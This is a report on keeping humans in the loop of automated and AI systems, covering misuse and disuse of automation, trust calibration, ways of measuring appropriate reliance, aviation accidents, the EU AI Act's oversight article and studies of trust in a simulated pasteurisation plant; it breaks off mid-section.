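# Keeping humans in the loop as a design principle: the evidence on degraded trust and on misuse and disuse of automation

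## What it means to be in the loop, and how reliance on automation goes wrong

Engineers and regulators use the term *human in the loop* for an arrangement in which a person takes part in each decision or action before it takes effect. For example, a navigation app might recommend that a driver heading to the airport leave the motorway two junctions early. The driver checks the recommendation against the traffic ahead and the roadworks on that side of town before deciding whether to take the exit.

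The idea applies well beyond dashboards. Radiologists read mammograms next to a program's markings, and caseworkers see a risk score before they decide whether to open an investigation. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, defines *automation* as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. That definition covers both examples, as well as AI systems. The *operator* is the person who uses or supervises the system, whatever their job title.

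*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) describes a central promise of having a human in the loop, which is that people will override an AI system's wrong recommendations. An *override* is any decision by the operator that departs from what the system recommends or does. The same paper adds that people often cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, so they follow bad advice and override good advice. Putting a person in the loop therefore does not guarantee good oversight by itself. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), likewise states in a checklist for organisations that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on its design and on how it works in practice.

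### In the loop, on the loop, outside it

The driver with the navigation app is in the loop because the car follows the app's directions only if the driver turns the wheel. If the car steers and brakes by itself while the driver watches the road, ready to take over, the driver is a *human on the loop*. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. A passenger in a driverless taxi with no controls and no remote supervisor is outside the loop.

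A system with a human in the loop waits for the person's answer before it acts, while a system with a human on the loop carries on unless the person intervenes. A person on the loop therefore has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act while the system is still running. Long stretches of watching make this harder. Researchers call the result the *out-of-the-loop problem*, a loss of awareness and skill that leaves an operator slow or unable to take over when automation fails. The name is a little confusing because the people it describes are, by design, on the loop.

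Labels such as "in the loop" describe a system's design and only loosely describe what the person does. For example, a clerk who clicks "approve" on every recommendation without reading it is formally in the loop.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Most of the vocabulary for how reliance on automation goes wrong comes from *Humans and Automation* (1997), in which Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people work with automated systems and grouped it under four terms.

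*Use* means voluntarily switching automation on or off, as when a driver sets the cruise control on an empty motorway and cancels it in heavy rain. Parasuraman and Riley found use hard to predict even in simple cases, because trust, workload and risk interact to influence it and people differ a great deal.

*Misuse* is relying on automation more than its performance warrants. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus. Misuse can involve poor monitoring or poor decisions. *Complacency* is checking an automated system too rarely to catch its failures, as when a driver following a navigation app has not glanced at a road sign for an hour. *Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, as when a driver turns into a closed street because the app recommends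 it, even though the barrier is in plain view.

*Disuse* is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. In Lee and See's example, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley. People who have answered twenty false alarms have a reason to ignore the next one, so their disuse has little to do with stubbornness.

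Designers and managers, rather than operators, commit *abuse* when they automate a function without considering how this affects the performance of the people who must work with it. The operator's job then consists of whatever tasks were not automated.

In November 1995 the Washington Metro's control centre barred controllers from letting train operators drive manually except in emergencies. On the evening of 6 January 1996 snow fell, and trains began to slide past station platforms. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), one controller told investigators that he had asked his superintendent several times for permission to let operators drive manually and was refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them. Train T-111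 overran two stations and reached 75 miles an hour under automatic control. It then ran through the last station on the line and hit a parked train, killing T-111's operator.

The operator radioed his speed to the control centre. The controller who took the call was worried, but he told investigators he had not felt he had an emergency in which he could overrule the policy and "put my job on the line". The NTSB attributed the probable cause to management and the board of directors, in part because they had not let employees use their own experience and judgment in safety decisions. Both men were on the loop in the ordinary sense, but the policy had taken away most of their power to intervene.

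### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Misuse and disuse are behaviors that researchers have mostly tried to explain through *trust*. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is the operator's behavior of following the automation, switching it on, or letting it run without intervening.

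Earlier writers had defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, and even the state of being at risk. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this framework, and reliance is a behaviour it may lead to. An operator may trust a system fully but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. People may also rely on a system without trusting it, as when a driver lost in a strange city follows an app she does not trust at all.

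*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which leads to disuse. Trust needs to vary with the situation because reliability does. A navigation app may be excellent on motorways and poor in villages where nobody reports closures. A driver who trusts it moderately everywhere has the average about right, but will still ignore good directions on the motorway and follow bad ones into a dead end in a village. Lee and See therefore add two further properties. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *Specificity* is how closely it attaches to a particular function of the system or to a particular moment.

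People need something to base all this on. Lee and See name three kinds of information:

- *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record, its reliability and its predictability. For the app, this is how often its routes have turned out faster.
- *Process* is how the automation works, and whether its methods suit the situation. A driver who knows that the app estimates traffic from other phones can guess that it will do badly on an empty lane.
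- *Purpose* is why the designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Directions meant for cars may send a lorry under a low bridge.

People also reason from one kind to another, for instance from a good record to a sound method. Lee and See read the research as showing that trust resting on a single basis tends to be volatile, while trust with several holds up better. (Lee had worked out the three bases with Neville Moray in 1992; their simulated pasteurisation plant, where trust fell and recovered as faults came and went, is covered below.) The practical advice for designers is to show operators more than a success rate, because a rate of 95 percent doesn't help a driver recognise the 5 percent of cases in which the system fails.

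### Measuring appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, which is harder to measure than it seems.

The simplest way to measure reliance is to record how much people follow the AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two such measures: the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they shift a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Neither shows whether the reliance was wise. A better approach reports how much correct advice people followed and how much incorrect advice they rejected. Raees and Papangelis (2026) call this the traditional view and found it in ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

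Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, saw a flaw in it. If a person ends up with the same answer as the AI, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given that answer anyway. They therefore had people decide twice, once before seeing the advice and once after, and counted only the cases where the first decision and the advice differed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same rule, on the ground that agreement from the start reveals nothing about reliance. Two scores come out of this:

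- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share that the person corrected.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the same driver makes 100 trips to the airport. Two roads lead there, and on any given day one of them is faster. The driver picks a road, looks at the app's choice, and then makes a final decision.

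| Who was right at first | Trips | What the driver then does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Stays with the shared choice | 60 |
| Only the app | 20 | Accepts 15 corrections | 15 |
| Only the driver | 10 | Keeps 4 right answers | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Stays with the shared mistake | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The driver therefore ends up with 60 + (20 × 0.75) + (10 × 0.4) = 79 right choices. The driver alone would have got 70 and the app alone 80. Perfect reliance, with both scores at 1, would give 90, because the driver and the app were both wrong on the other ten trips.

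With the app, the driver got nine more trips right than without it, but one fewer than the app would have alone. Whether that counts as success depends on the comparison. Schemmer and colleagues set a strict standard, calling reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The driver narrowly misses that standard, since with the same 15 corrections, keeping five right answers would have tied the app and keeping six would have beaten it.

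The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of comparison. The app was wrong on 20 trips, and the driver ended up wrong on 16 of them, so the traditional over-reliance rate is 80 percent. But on 10 of those 16, the driver had already made the mistake without any help. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these trips, which leaves 10 where the driver was right at first. The driver gave up the right answer on 6 of them, a rate of 60 percent. Raees and Papangelis, in their appendix, divide the same 6 trips by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20 percent. A reader who sees an over-reliance rate without its formula should check the denominator.

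Looking separately at cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong can also change how a design is judged. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations to the AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance, so the gain must have come from cases where the AI was right. Explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI, but there was no sign that they made anyone better at catching its errors, which is usually the reason for having a human in the loop.

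*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) raises a fair objection to the whole approach. It argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis, and it separates how likely people are to follow advice from how well they can tell good advice from bad. The scores depend on how each choice turned out, which the driver could not know in advance. If nothing on the road distinguishes the app's 10 lone errors from its 20 useful corrections, the best policy is to follow it every time, which yields 80 right choices and a relative self-reliance of zero. Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this. They write that where errors are random, people should go with whichever party is better on average, and that a perfect pair of scores is a theoretical goal. A low score alone therefore cannot show whether an operator was careless or had no way to tell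 good advice from bad.

The two-step procedure, in which people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, is also a form of *cognitive forcing*, meaning any procedure that makes people think for themselves. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance in experiments, and 20 of their 22 studies used a procedure with more than one step. Laboratory scores may therefore overstate how well people rely on a machine at work when they see its recommendation first.

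### Why a trust questionnaire will not do

All this is laborious, and it is easier to ask people how much they trust the system. A typical questionnaire asks them to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" from one to seven. But the ratings are only loosely related to how people behave, and hardly related at all to the quality of that behaviour.

In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program set up to be wrong half the time. One group saw only the program's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had weighed most in it. Average trust was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. But people with highlighting accepted more of the corrections they needed, with relative AI reliance of 38.9 percent compared with 29.6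 percent in the other group. Relative self-reliance was around 70 percent in both. The difference in AI reliance is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so the size of the effect deserves some caution.

Larger differences in trust between individuals do predict how often they follow an AI's recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust and willingness to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. That accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations, but it doesn't show whether they were right to do so. The same study found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the system. Presumably these are the people one would want in the loop, because they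 check the system's recommendations, but a manager aiming for high trust scores would see them as a problem.

Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high for complacency detected 53.4 percent of its failures and those who scored low detected 18.7 percent, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, but say this possibility needs more study.

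Tests of skill with AI have a similar problem. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that self-reports measure what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself.

Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. One reason is that people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Twenty of the 22 studies collected ratings alongside behavioural measures, and these ratings are still useful for learning how people experienced a system. The behavioural evidence also has weaknesses. Twenty of the studies relied on lay people or online crowd-workers, seven used a simulated AI, and few followed anyone over time, so we cannot assume the scores predict how a radiologist will behave after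 a year with the same software.

A single rating of the whole system can't show whether a person relies on it appropriately, because that depends on whether they follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Two drivers could both give the app six out of seven, and both switch to its road on 21 of the 30 trips where they disagree with it. If one accepts all 20 good corrections and abandons only one correct choice of their own, they take the right road on 89 of 100 trips. If the other accepts only 11 good corrections and abandons all ten of their correct choices, they take the right road on 71.

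## The principle in design frameworks and law: from NASA in 1991 to the EU AI Act

Much of today's guidance on keeping people involved in automated work goes back to airliner cockpits. By 1991, highly automated two-pilot airliners had been in service for ten years, and accident rates in US air transport had held level or fallen. Even so, the airlines' trade body, the Air Transport Association, complained that the industry lacked a scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine. Charles Billings set out to supply one for NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991).

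### Billings's chain of principles

Billings starts from responsibility. The pilot in command answers for the safety of the flight, and US regulations give that pilot almost unlimited authority to secure it. Automation can also fail, sometimes in ways that nobody foresaw, and someone then has to take over. He concludes that the human operator must be in command, and goes on to list what command depends on:

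- *Involvement*: to command effectively, the operator needs an active role, either flying the aircraft or managing the people and machines that fly it.
- *Information*: to stay involved, the operator needs a steady flow of information about the state and progress of the flight.
- *Monitoring*: the operator must be able to check on the automation itself, because it is fallible.
- *Predictability*: a pilot recognises a failure by comparing what the system is doing with what it normally does. If its normal behaviour is erratic, the pilot has nothing to compare.

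Billings adds that the automation should monitor the pilot as well, because people also fail, and that pilots, controllers and computers need information about one another's intent. For example, a flight computer can warn about a wrong turn only if it has the crew's intended route.

Billings applied these principles to the choice between what he called management by consent and management by exception, which correspond closely to having a person in the loop and on the loop. He thought management by consent might keep pilots more involved, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to stop the consent from becoming perfunctory. He also opposed hard limits on what a pilot could make an aircraft do, unless there were compelling reasons for them, and preferred soft limits, which a pilot can override. In one incident report, a crew had needed an abrupt turn at 50 degrees of bank to avoid a collision.

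### The accidents behind it

In August 1987, a Northwest airliner took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. Without the extra lift these wing surfaces give at low speed, it crashed just beyond the runway, killing all but one of the 155 people on board. The crew had not used the checklist that covers the flaps, and the takeoff warning system, which should have alerted them, also failed. A year later, a Delta airliner crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth after the same combination of failures, killing 14. Billings suspected that after years of dependable service, pilots had come to treat such warnings as their first line of defence, although manufacturers had installed them as a backup to the checklist.

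Other crews missed what working automation was doing. In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet when one of its four engines lost power. The autopilot could not control the rudder, so it compensated by holding one wing down, and the crew did not notice that it was reaching its limits. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled and dived more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. In February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 approached Bangalore in a descent mode that keeps the engines at idle. Its speed fell to 25 knots below the normal approach speed, and the crew began to recover at a height of 140 feet, too late to prevent a crash. More than 90 people died.

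In 1984, a Scandinavian Airlines crew landing in New York relied on an automatic throttle that had been unreliable for about a month. The plane crossed the start of the runway 50 knots too fast and ended up in the water near the far end.

All these aircraft had a qualified pilot in formal command, and this did not prevent the accidents, which is a good reason for adding the other principles. But the same accidents show that a pilot can have everything the principles list as necessary for command and still not notice a failure. Billings himself points out that the 747's instruments displayed several clear signs that the autopilot was near its limits.

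Accident reports are also a biased sample, because they cover flights on which both the automation and the crew failed and leave out those on which an alert pilot caught the fault in time. Billings had incident reports as well, from a confidential scheme that NASA ran for the aviation regulator, but people file these voluntarily, so nobody can calculate from them how often crews rescue a flight.

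He argued for the value of a human crew by pointing to failures that no designer had planned for. In 1989, an engine on a DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The crew kept the aircraft flying as far as the airport at Sioux City, where it crashed on landing, killing 111 of the 296 people on board. Accident investigators later concluded from simulations that the damaged aircraft could not have landed successfully, and praised the crew for exceeding reasonable expectations. It is a strong example of human improvisation, although the failure was in an engine, not the automation.

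### What later frameworks kept and changed

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, turned much of this into numbered rules in its human factors standard. Under the 2003 edition, designers must keep the user in command, give the user meaningful tasks at every level of automation, and make the system's behaviour predictable. They must also ensure that people can recover from an emergency, or work by hand, if the automation fails. The FAA cites Billings for all four requirements. Under the standard, automation should also not be able to veto the user's actions unless the user has too little time to decide.

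Billings drew human involvement as a single line, from high under manual control to low under highly automated operation. The FAA standard likewise has a table of levels of automation, from high to low. On a line like this, every increase in automation appears to reduce human control.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejected that assumption in 2020 and proposed separate axes for how much the computer does and how much control the person has. A piano gives its player a lot of control with no automation. An airbag is fully automatic because nobody could deploy one by hand in time. A phone camera is high on both axes, since it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer picks the subject and the moment, sees the picture and can retake it. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for this combination in most consequential systems. The two axes are a useful correction to the single line,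 but they describe what a design offers, and a photographer may ignore every control on the camera.

Shneiderman also dislikes describing AI as a teammate. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, summarises the worry that the teammate idea may lead people to lose oversight and control. Xu accepts talk of collaboration with AI, as long as people keep the leading role and ultimate authority.

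AI makes Billings's demand for predictability harder to meet. Xu contrasts older automation, whose output was deterministic, with AI systems, whose output is probabilistic and depends on context. Billings anticipated part of this problem when he advised that systems that make decisions should probably not adapt with experience, because pilots would find them harder to predict. An overseer who cannot predict each output can still learn how often a system errs and in which kinds of cases, but this takes data from many cases, and a person who handles them one at a time may never see that data.

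In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which list human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements. The group thought that involving a person in every decision was in many cases neither possible nor desirable, and it described three arrangements. With a human in the loop, people can intervene in every decision cycle. With a human on the loop, they can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor its operation, which is a broader meaning than this report has used so far. With a human in command, they oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, if at all. Where people can exercise less oversight, the group wanted more testing and stricter governance. A person in command under the guidelines may be a manager who never sees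 an individual decision, unlike Billings's commander, who sits in the cockpit.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight among several people. One of their examples is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report before it does harm. In the *systemic* layer, a developer or safety officer reviews results across many patients, notices that the model is getting worse, and has it retrained. In the *compliance* layer, a compliance officer checks that the hospital is meeting its legal and contractual duties, and can demand changes if it isn't. Some faults are visible only in the systemic layer. For example, a radiologist who reads one scan at a time is unlikely to notice that the software misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another.

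The same framework fills the gap in Billings's chain by separating the steps between information and action. Overseers must have access to the relevant signs, detect them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they also need authority, skill, willingness and a feasible action. The China Airlines crew had the information but did not detect it. The Washington Metro controllers in 1996 knew that train operators wanted manual control but lacked the authority to allow it.

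Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three standards of success, each harder to meet than the one before. Under the first, the overseer only has to take over when the AI fails. Under the second, the overseer has to find the AI's errors and decide whether to override them. Under the third, the person and the AI together have to do better than either would alone, which is also how Schemmer and colleagues defined appropriate reliance.

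| Framework | What it asks for | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Billings | A pilot in command who is involved and informed | Accidents, incident reports, field studies and 35 years of work with the industry |
| FAA | The same, as rules for designers | Earlier guidance, often by Billings, with research cited for individual rules |
| Shneiderman | High human control alongside high automation | Argument from examples of design |
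| EU expert group | A degree of oversight that suits the system | Expert agreement and public consultation |
| Gaube and colleagues | Several layers of people who can monitor and intervene | Agreement among experts at a 2025 seminar, informed by earlier research |

All five documents aim to let people intervene, but they differ on where in the process to place them and how much of the work they should see. None is based mainly on experiments comparing the same work with and without an overseer. The FAA comes closest by telling designers to run trials with people in the loop and to test systems in failure as well as in normal operation, but it offers this as a way to check an arrangement and not as evidence that the arrangement works.

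### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, policing and border control, and AI safety components in regulated products. The European Commission's web page *Article 14* gives the text of this requirement as of 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires *providers*, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines misuse as using a system for something other than its intended purpose, so a recruiter who relies too heavily on a hiring tool is not necessarily misusing it in the legal sense.

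Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system or specifies them for the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, to carry out. For example, a hiring tool might block each rejection until someone has opened the application, or the provider might tell employers to have a second recruiter review a sample of rejections.

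Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a recruiter using software that scores job applications, the five points would work out roughly as follows:

- (a) *Understand and monitor the system.* The recruiter knows which jobs the developers tested it on, and can spot anomalies, such as a sudden run of low scores for applicants from one college.
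- (b) *Stay aware of automation bias.* The recruiter knows that a high score may make a weak application look better than it is.
- (c) *Interpret the output correctly.* The recruiter understands that a score of 70 does not mean a 70 percent chance of succeeding in the job.
- (d) *Decide against the system.* The recruiter can leave the tool unused for a particular vacancy, or disregard, override or reverse a score.
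- (e) *Intervene or stop it.* The recruiter can halt the tool through a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state. For hiring software this may only mean pausing the queue. A car that stopped dead in the fast lane would not meet the condition.

The EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name but attaches only a weak duty to it. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, but people who know about over-reliance can still over-rely. The same paragraph requires that overseers be able to override the system, but it doesn't warn them against rejecting good recommendations. It therefore addresses what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, but not disuse.

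Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly provides the working conditions that Gaube and colleagues consider essential. But neither provision sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies this as an unsolved problem. Checking that a stop button exists is far easier than testing whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough, because both are hard to define.

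Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each wrongly confirmed one false match in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in 25. But two people comparing the same similar faces will probably make some of the same mistakes, and in the worst case the second check adds nothing. A second overseer can also weaken the first, because responsibility may become diffuse between them. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they worked through a hiring example with two designated overseers.

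The two-person check has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the second check where an error would do serious harm.

### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 is not yet binding, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The Act's general starting date was August 2026, and all of its rules were due to apply by August 2027. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old starting date.

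The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

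The lawmakers' main reason was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

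### Four claims that evidence can test

The frameworks mix a view about responsibility with a prediction about results. Someone might want a named person to answer for every decision to refuse a loan, even if that person made the decisions no more accurate. Experiments cannot settle whether that is worth the expense. But Article 14 aims to reduce risk, and Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Oversight that is meant to reduce harm depends on four claims:

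1. Automation will sometimes fail.
2. A person in the loop can notice when it does.
3. That person can then make a better decision than the system, and make it in time.
4. The errors that people prevent outnumber the errors that they add.

The accidents Billings describes are enough to show that automation fails, and Xu cites a public database of more than 1,000 AI incidents. How often a given system fails also matters, because rare failures do less harm overall but are harder to stay alert for. Researchers can test whether people notice failures by planting known faults and counting how many the operators catch. The accidents suggest that people don't notice reliably. To test whether people decide better than the automation, and in time, researchers have to compare the operator's decision with the one it replaced and record how long it took. The FAA's exception for urgent cases implies that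 people are sometimes too slow.

The balance between errors prevented and errors added is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. An overseer who corrects 40 percent of these errors fixes 20 cases. But the overseer also sees the 950 correct answers and will override some of them. Wrongly overriding 2 percent of them adds 19 errors, for a net reduction of one. At 3 percent, the overseer adds about 28 errors, more than the 20 fixed, so the system would have done better alone.

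In symbols, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the overseer spoils. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

A more reliable system makes this condition harder to meet. If the system gets only 10 cases in 1,000 wrong, the same overseer fixes four. Wrongly changing four of the 990 correct answers, about 0.4 percent, would cancel the benefit. An overseer who fixed more errors than they caused before an upgrade may therefore cause more than they fix afterward, without doing anything differently.

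A simple count treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. A hospital might accept ten unnecessary repeat scans to catch one missed haemorrhage. It should then weight each error by the harm it does and make the same comparison.

The four claims can also hold in one workplace and fail in another. A pilot has years of training, direct instruments and a strong personal interest in a safe landing. A caseworker with a risk score and 60 files to finish by Friday may have none of these advantages.

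### Green's objection, and the replies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that governments wrote them without checking whether people can do the oversight required. According to Green, the available evidence suggests that they cannot. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty and controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing their faults. Experiments with doctors, covered below, test how often overseers miss errors.

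Green argues that human oversight creates a false sense of security and helps vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm. Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that scores claims for fraud, and critics object that it flags too many honest people. The agency replies that a caseworker makes every final decision, and the vendor adds that its product only gives advice. But the caseworker has four minutes per claim and cannot see how the tool arrived at the score. When an honest claimant loses their benefits, the caseworker is the obvious person to blame, and the tool remains unchanged.

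His alternative is *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify using one for the decision at all and show that empirical evidence supports the form of human oversight it proposes. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency may go ahead only if it wins approval. The benefits agency could count caseworkers with four minutes per claim as a safeguard only if it had evidence that they catch enough of the tool's mistakes.

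Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Green's point that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, and they acknowledge that overseers can add errors and biases of their own. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they regard many of these failures as design faults that organisations can correct. Better alerts, clearer rules for when to intervene and more time per case would help, as would removing productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

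The layers in their framework also address part of the objection, because an analyst with a year of outcomes can see that the fraud tool flags too many honest people, even though the caseworker cannot. But approval before adoption cannot by itself protect anyone from a model that worked when the public reviewed it and deteriorated later.

The evidence for this reply is still limited. Gaube and colleagues tried their template for planning oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in revealed unclear responsibilities and other problems that people might otherwise have missed. But the researchers did not measure whether overseers in a redesigned arrangement caught more errors, so Green could fairly say that the central assumption remains untested.

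The two sides disagree more about the burden of proof than about people. Green would allow human oversight where evidence supports it, and Gaube and colleagues also want evidence that it reduces harm. But Green would make an agency without such evidence wait, whereas designers of oversight would usually start with a sensible arrangement and improve it. Green's stricter rule seems right where a public body can cut off someone's income and that person has no choice about the tool, but it would be harder to justify for a hospital replacing one scan reader with a slightly better one.

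Article 14 of the EU AI Act is closer to the designers' side, since it requires neither proof that overseers catch errors nor public approval. But the European standards bodies are still writing most of the standards for high-risk systems, and they could include a test with planted errors before the first duties for those systems apply in December 2027.

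## How trust falls and recovers: the simulated pasteurisation plant

Operators rarely know exactly how reliable an automated system is, so they decide whether to leave it running partly by how much they trust it. From the late 1980s, Neville Moray, Muir and John Lee (later co-author of Lee and See) studied how that trust changes. They had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, then made parts of it malfunction. The operators could switch between automatic and manual control, which let the researchers compare operators' stated trust in the automation with how much they used it.

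### Running the plant

Pasteurisation heats a liquid enough to kill germs but not enough to spoil it. Jieun Lee rebuilt Muir's simulated raw-milk plant for a replication, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). A pump moves milk from a vat through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, colder milk returns to the start, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the first vat, which would shut down the plant. The operator can type in a flow rate for the pump or switch to an automatic controller that matches the incoming flow.

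*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with this plant. They varied how accurately the pump delivered the requested flow and how accurately its display showed the actual flow. Each could be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount, which made nine versions of the plant. In Jieun Lee's rebuilt version, a pump with a constant error delivered 10 percent too much, so an operator who asked for a rate of 50 got 55. After each run, operators answered questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a line 100 millimetres long.

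Lee and Moray ran their experiments later but published first, in 1992. Their simulated plant had two pumps and a heater, each of which participants could control manually or leave on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust out of 10 after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

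### What the faults did

Trust rose slightly while the pump worked, dropped sharply after each of the two faults, and then took several trials to recover. In Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation that came out of this work, the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. Operators who faced a continuing fault trusted the automation least when the fault began, then regained some but not all of their lost trust while it continued, presumably because they had learned what the fault did and how to work around it.

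Muir and Moray found that operators judged the automation mainly by its competence. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust also spread between functions of the same component, but not to separate components. An operator who distrusted the pump's display, for instance, might come to distrust its control of the flow while still trusting a valve further down the line.

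Some later experiments with automated driving found that trust recovered more fully. Jieun Lee cites one in which drivers' trust dipped just after the car asked them to take over, then kept rising as the car drove without errors. How far trust recovers seems to depend on the size and type of the fault and on what people know about it, so we can't infer a general recovery time from the simulated plant.

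### A model in which trust has a memory

Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation in which trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, how much the plant has just produced, and whether a fault has occurred. The first term makes trust change gradually, because people adjust an existing opinion instead of forming a new one each time.

A simplified version with invented weights shows how this works. Trust and output are both scores out of 10:

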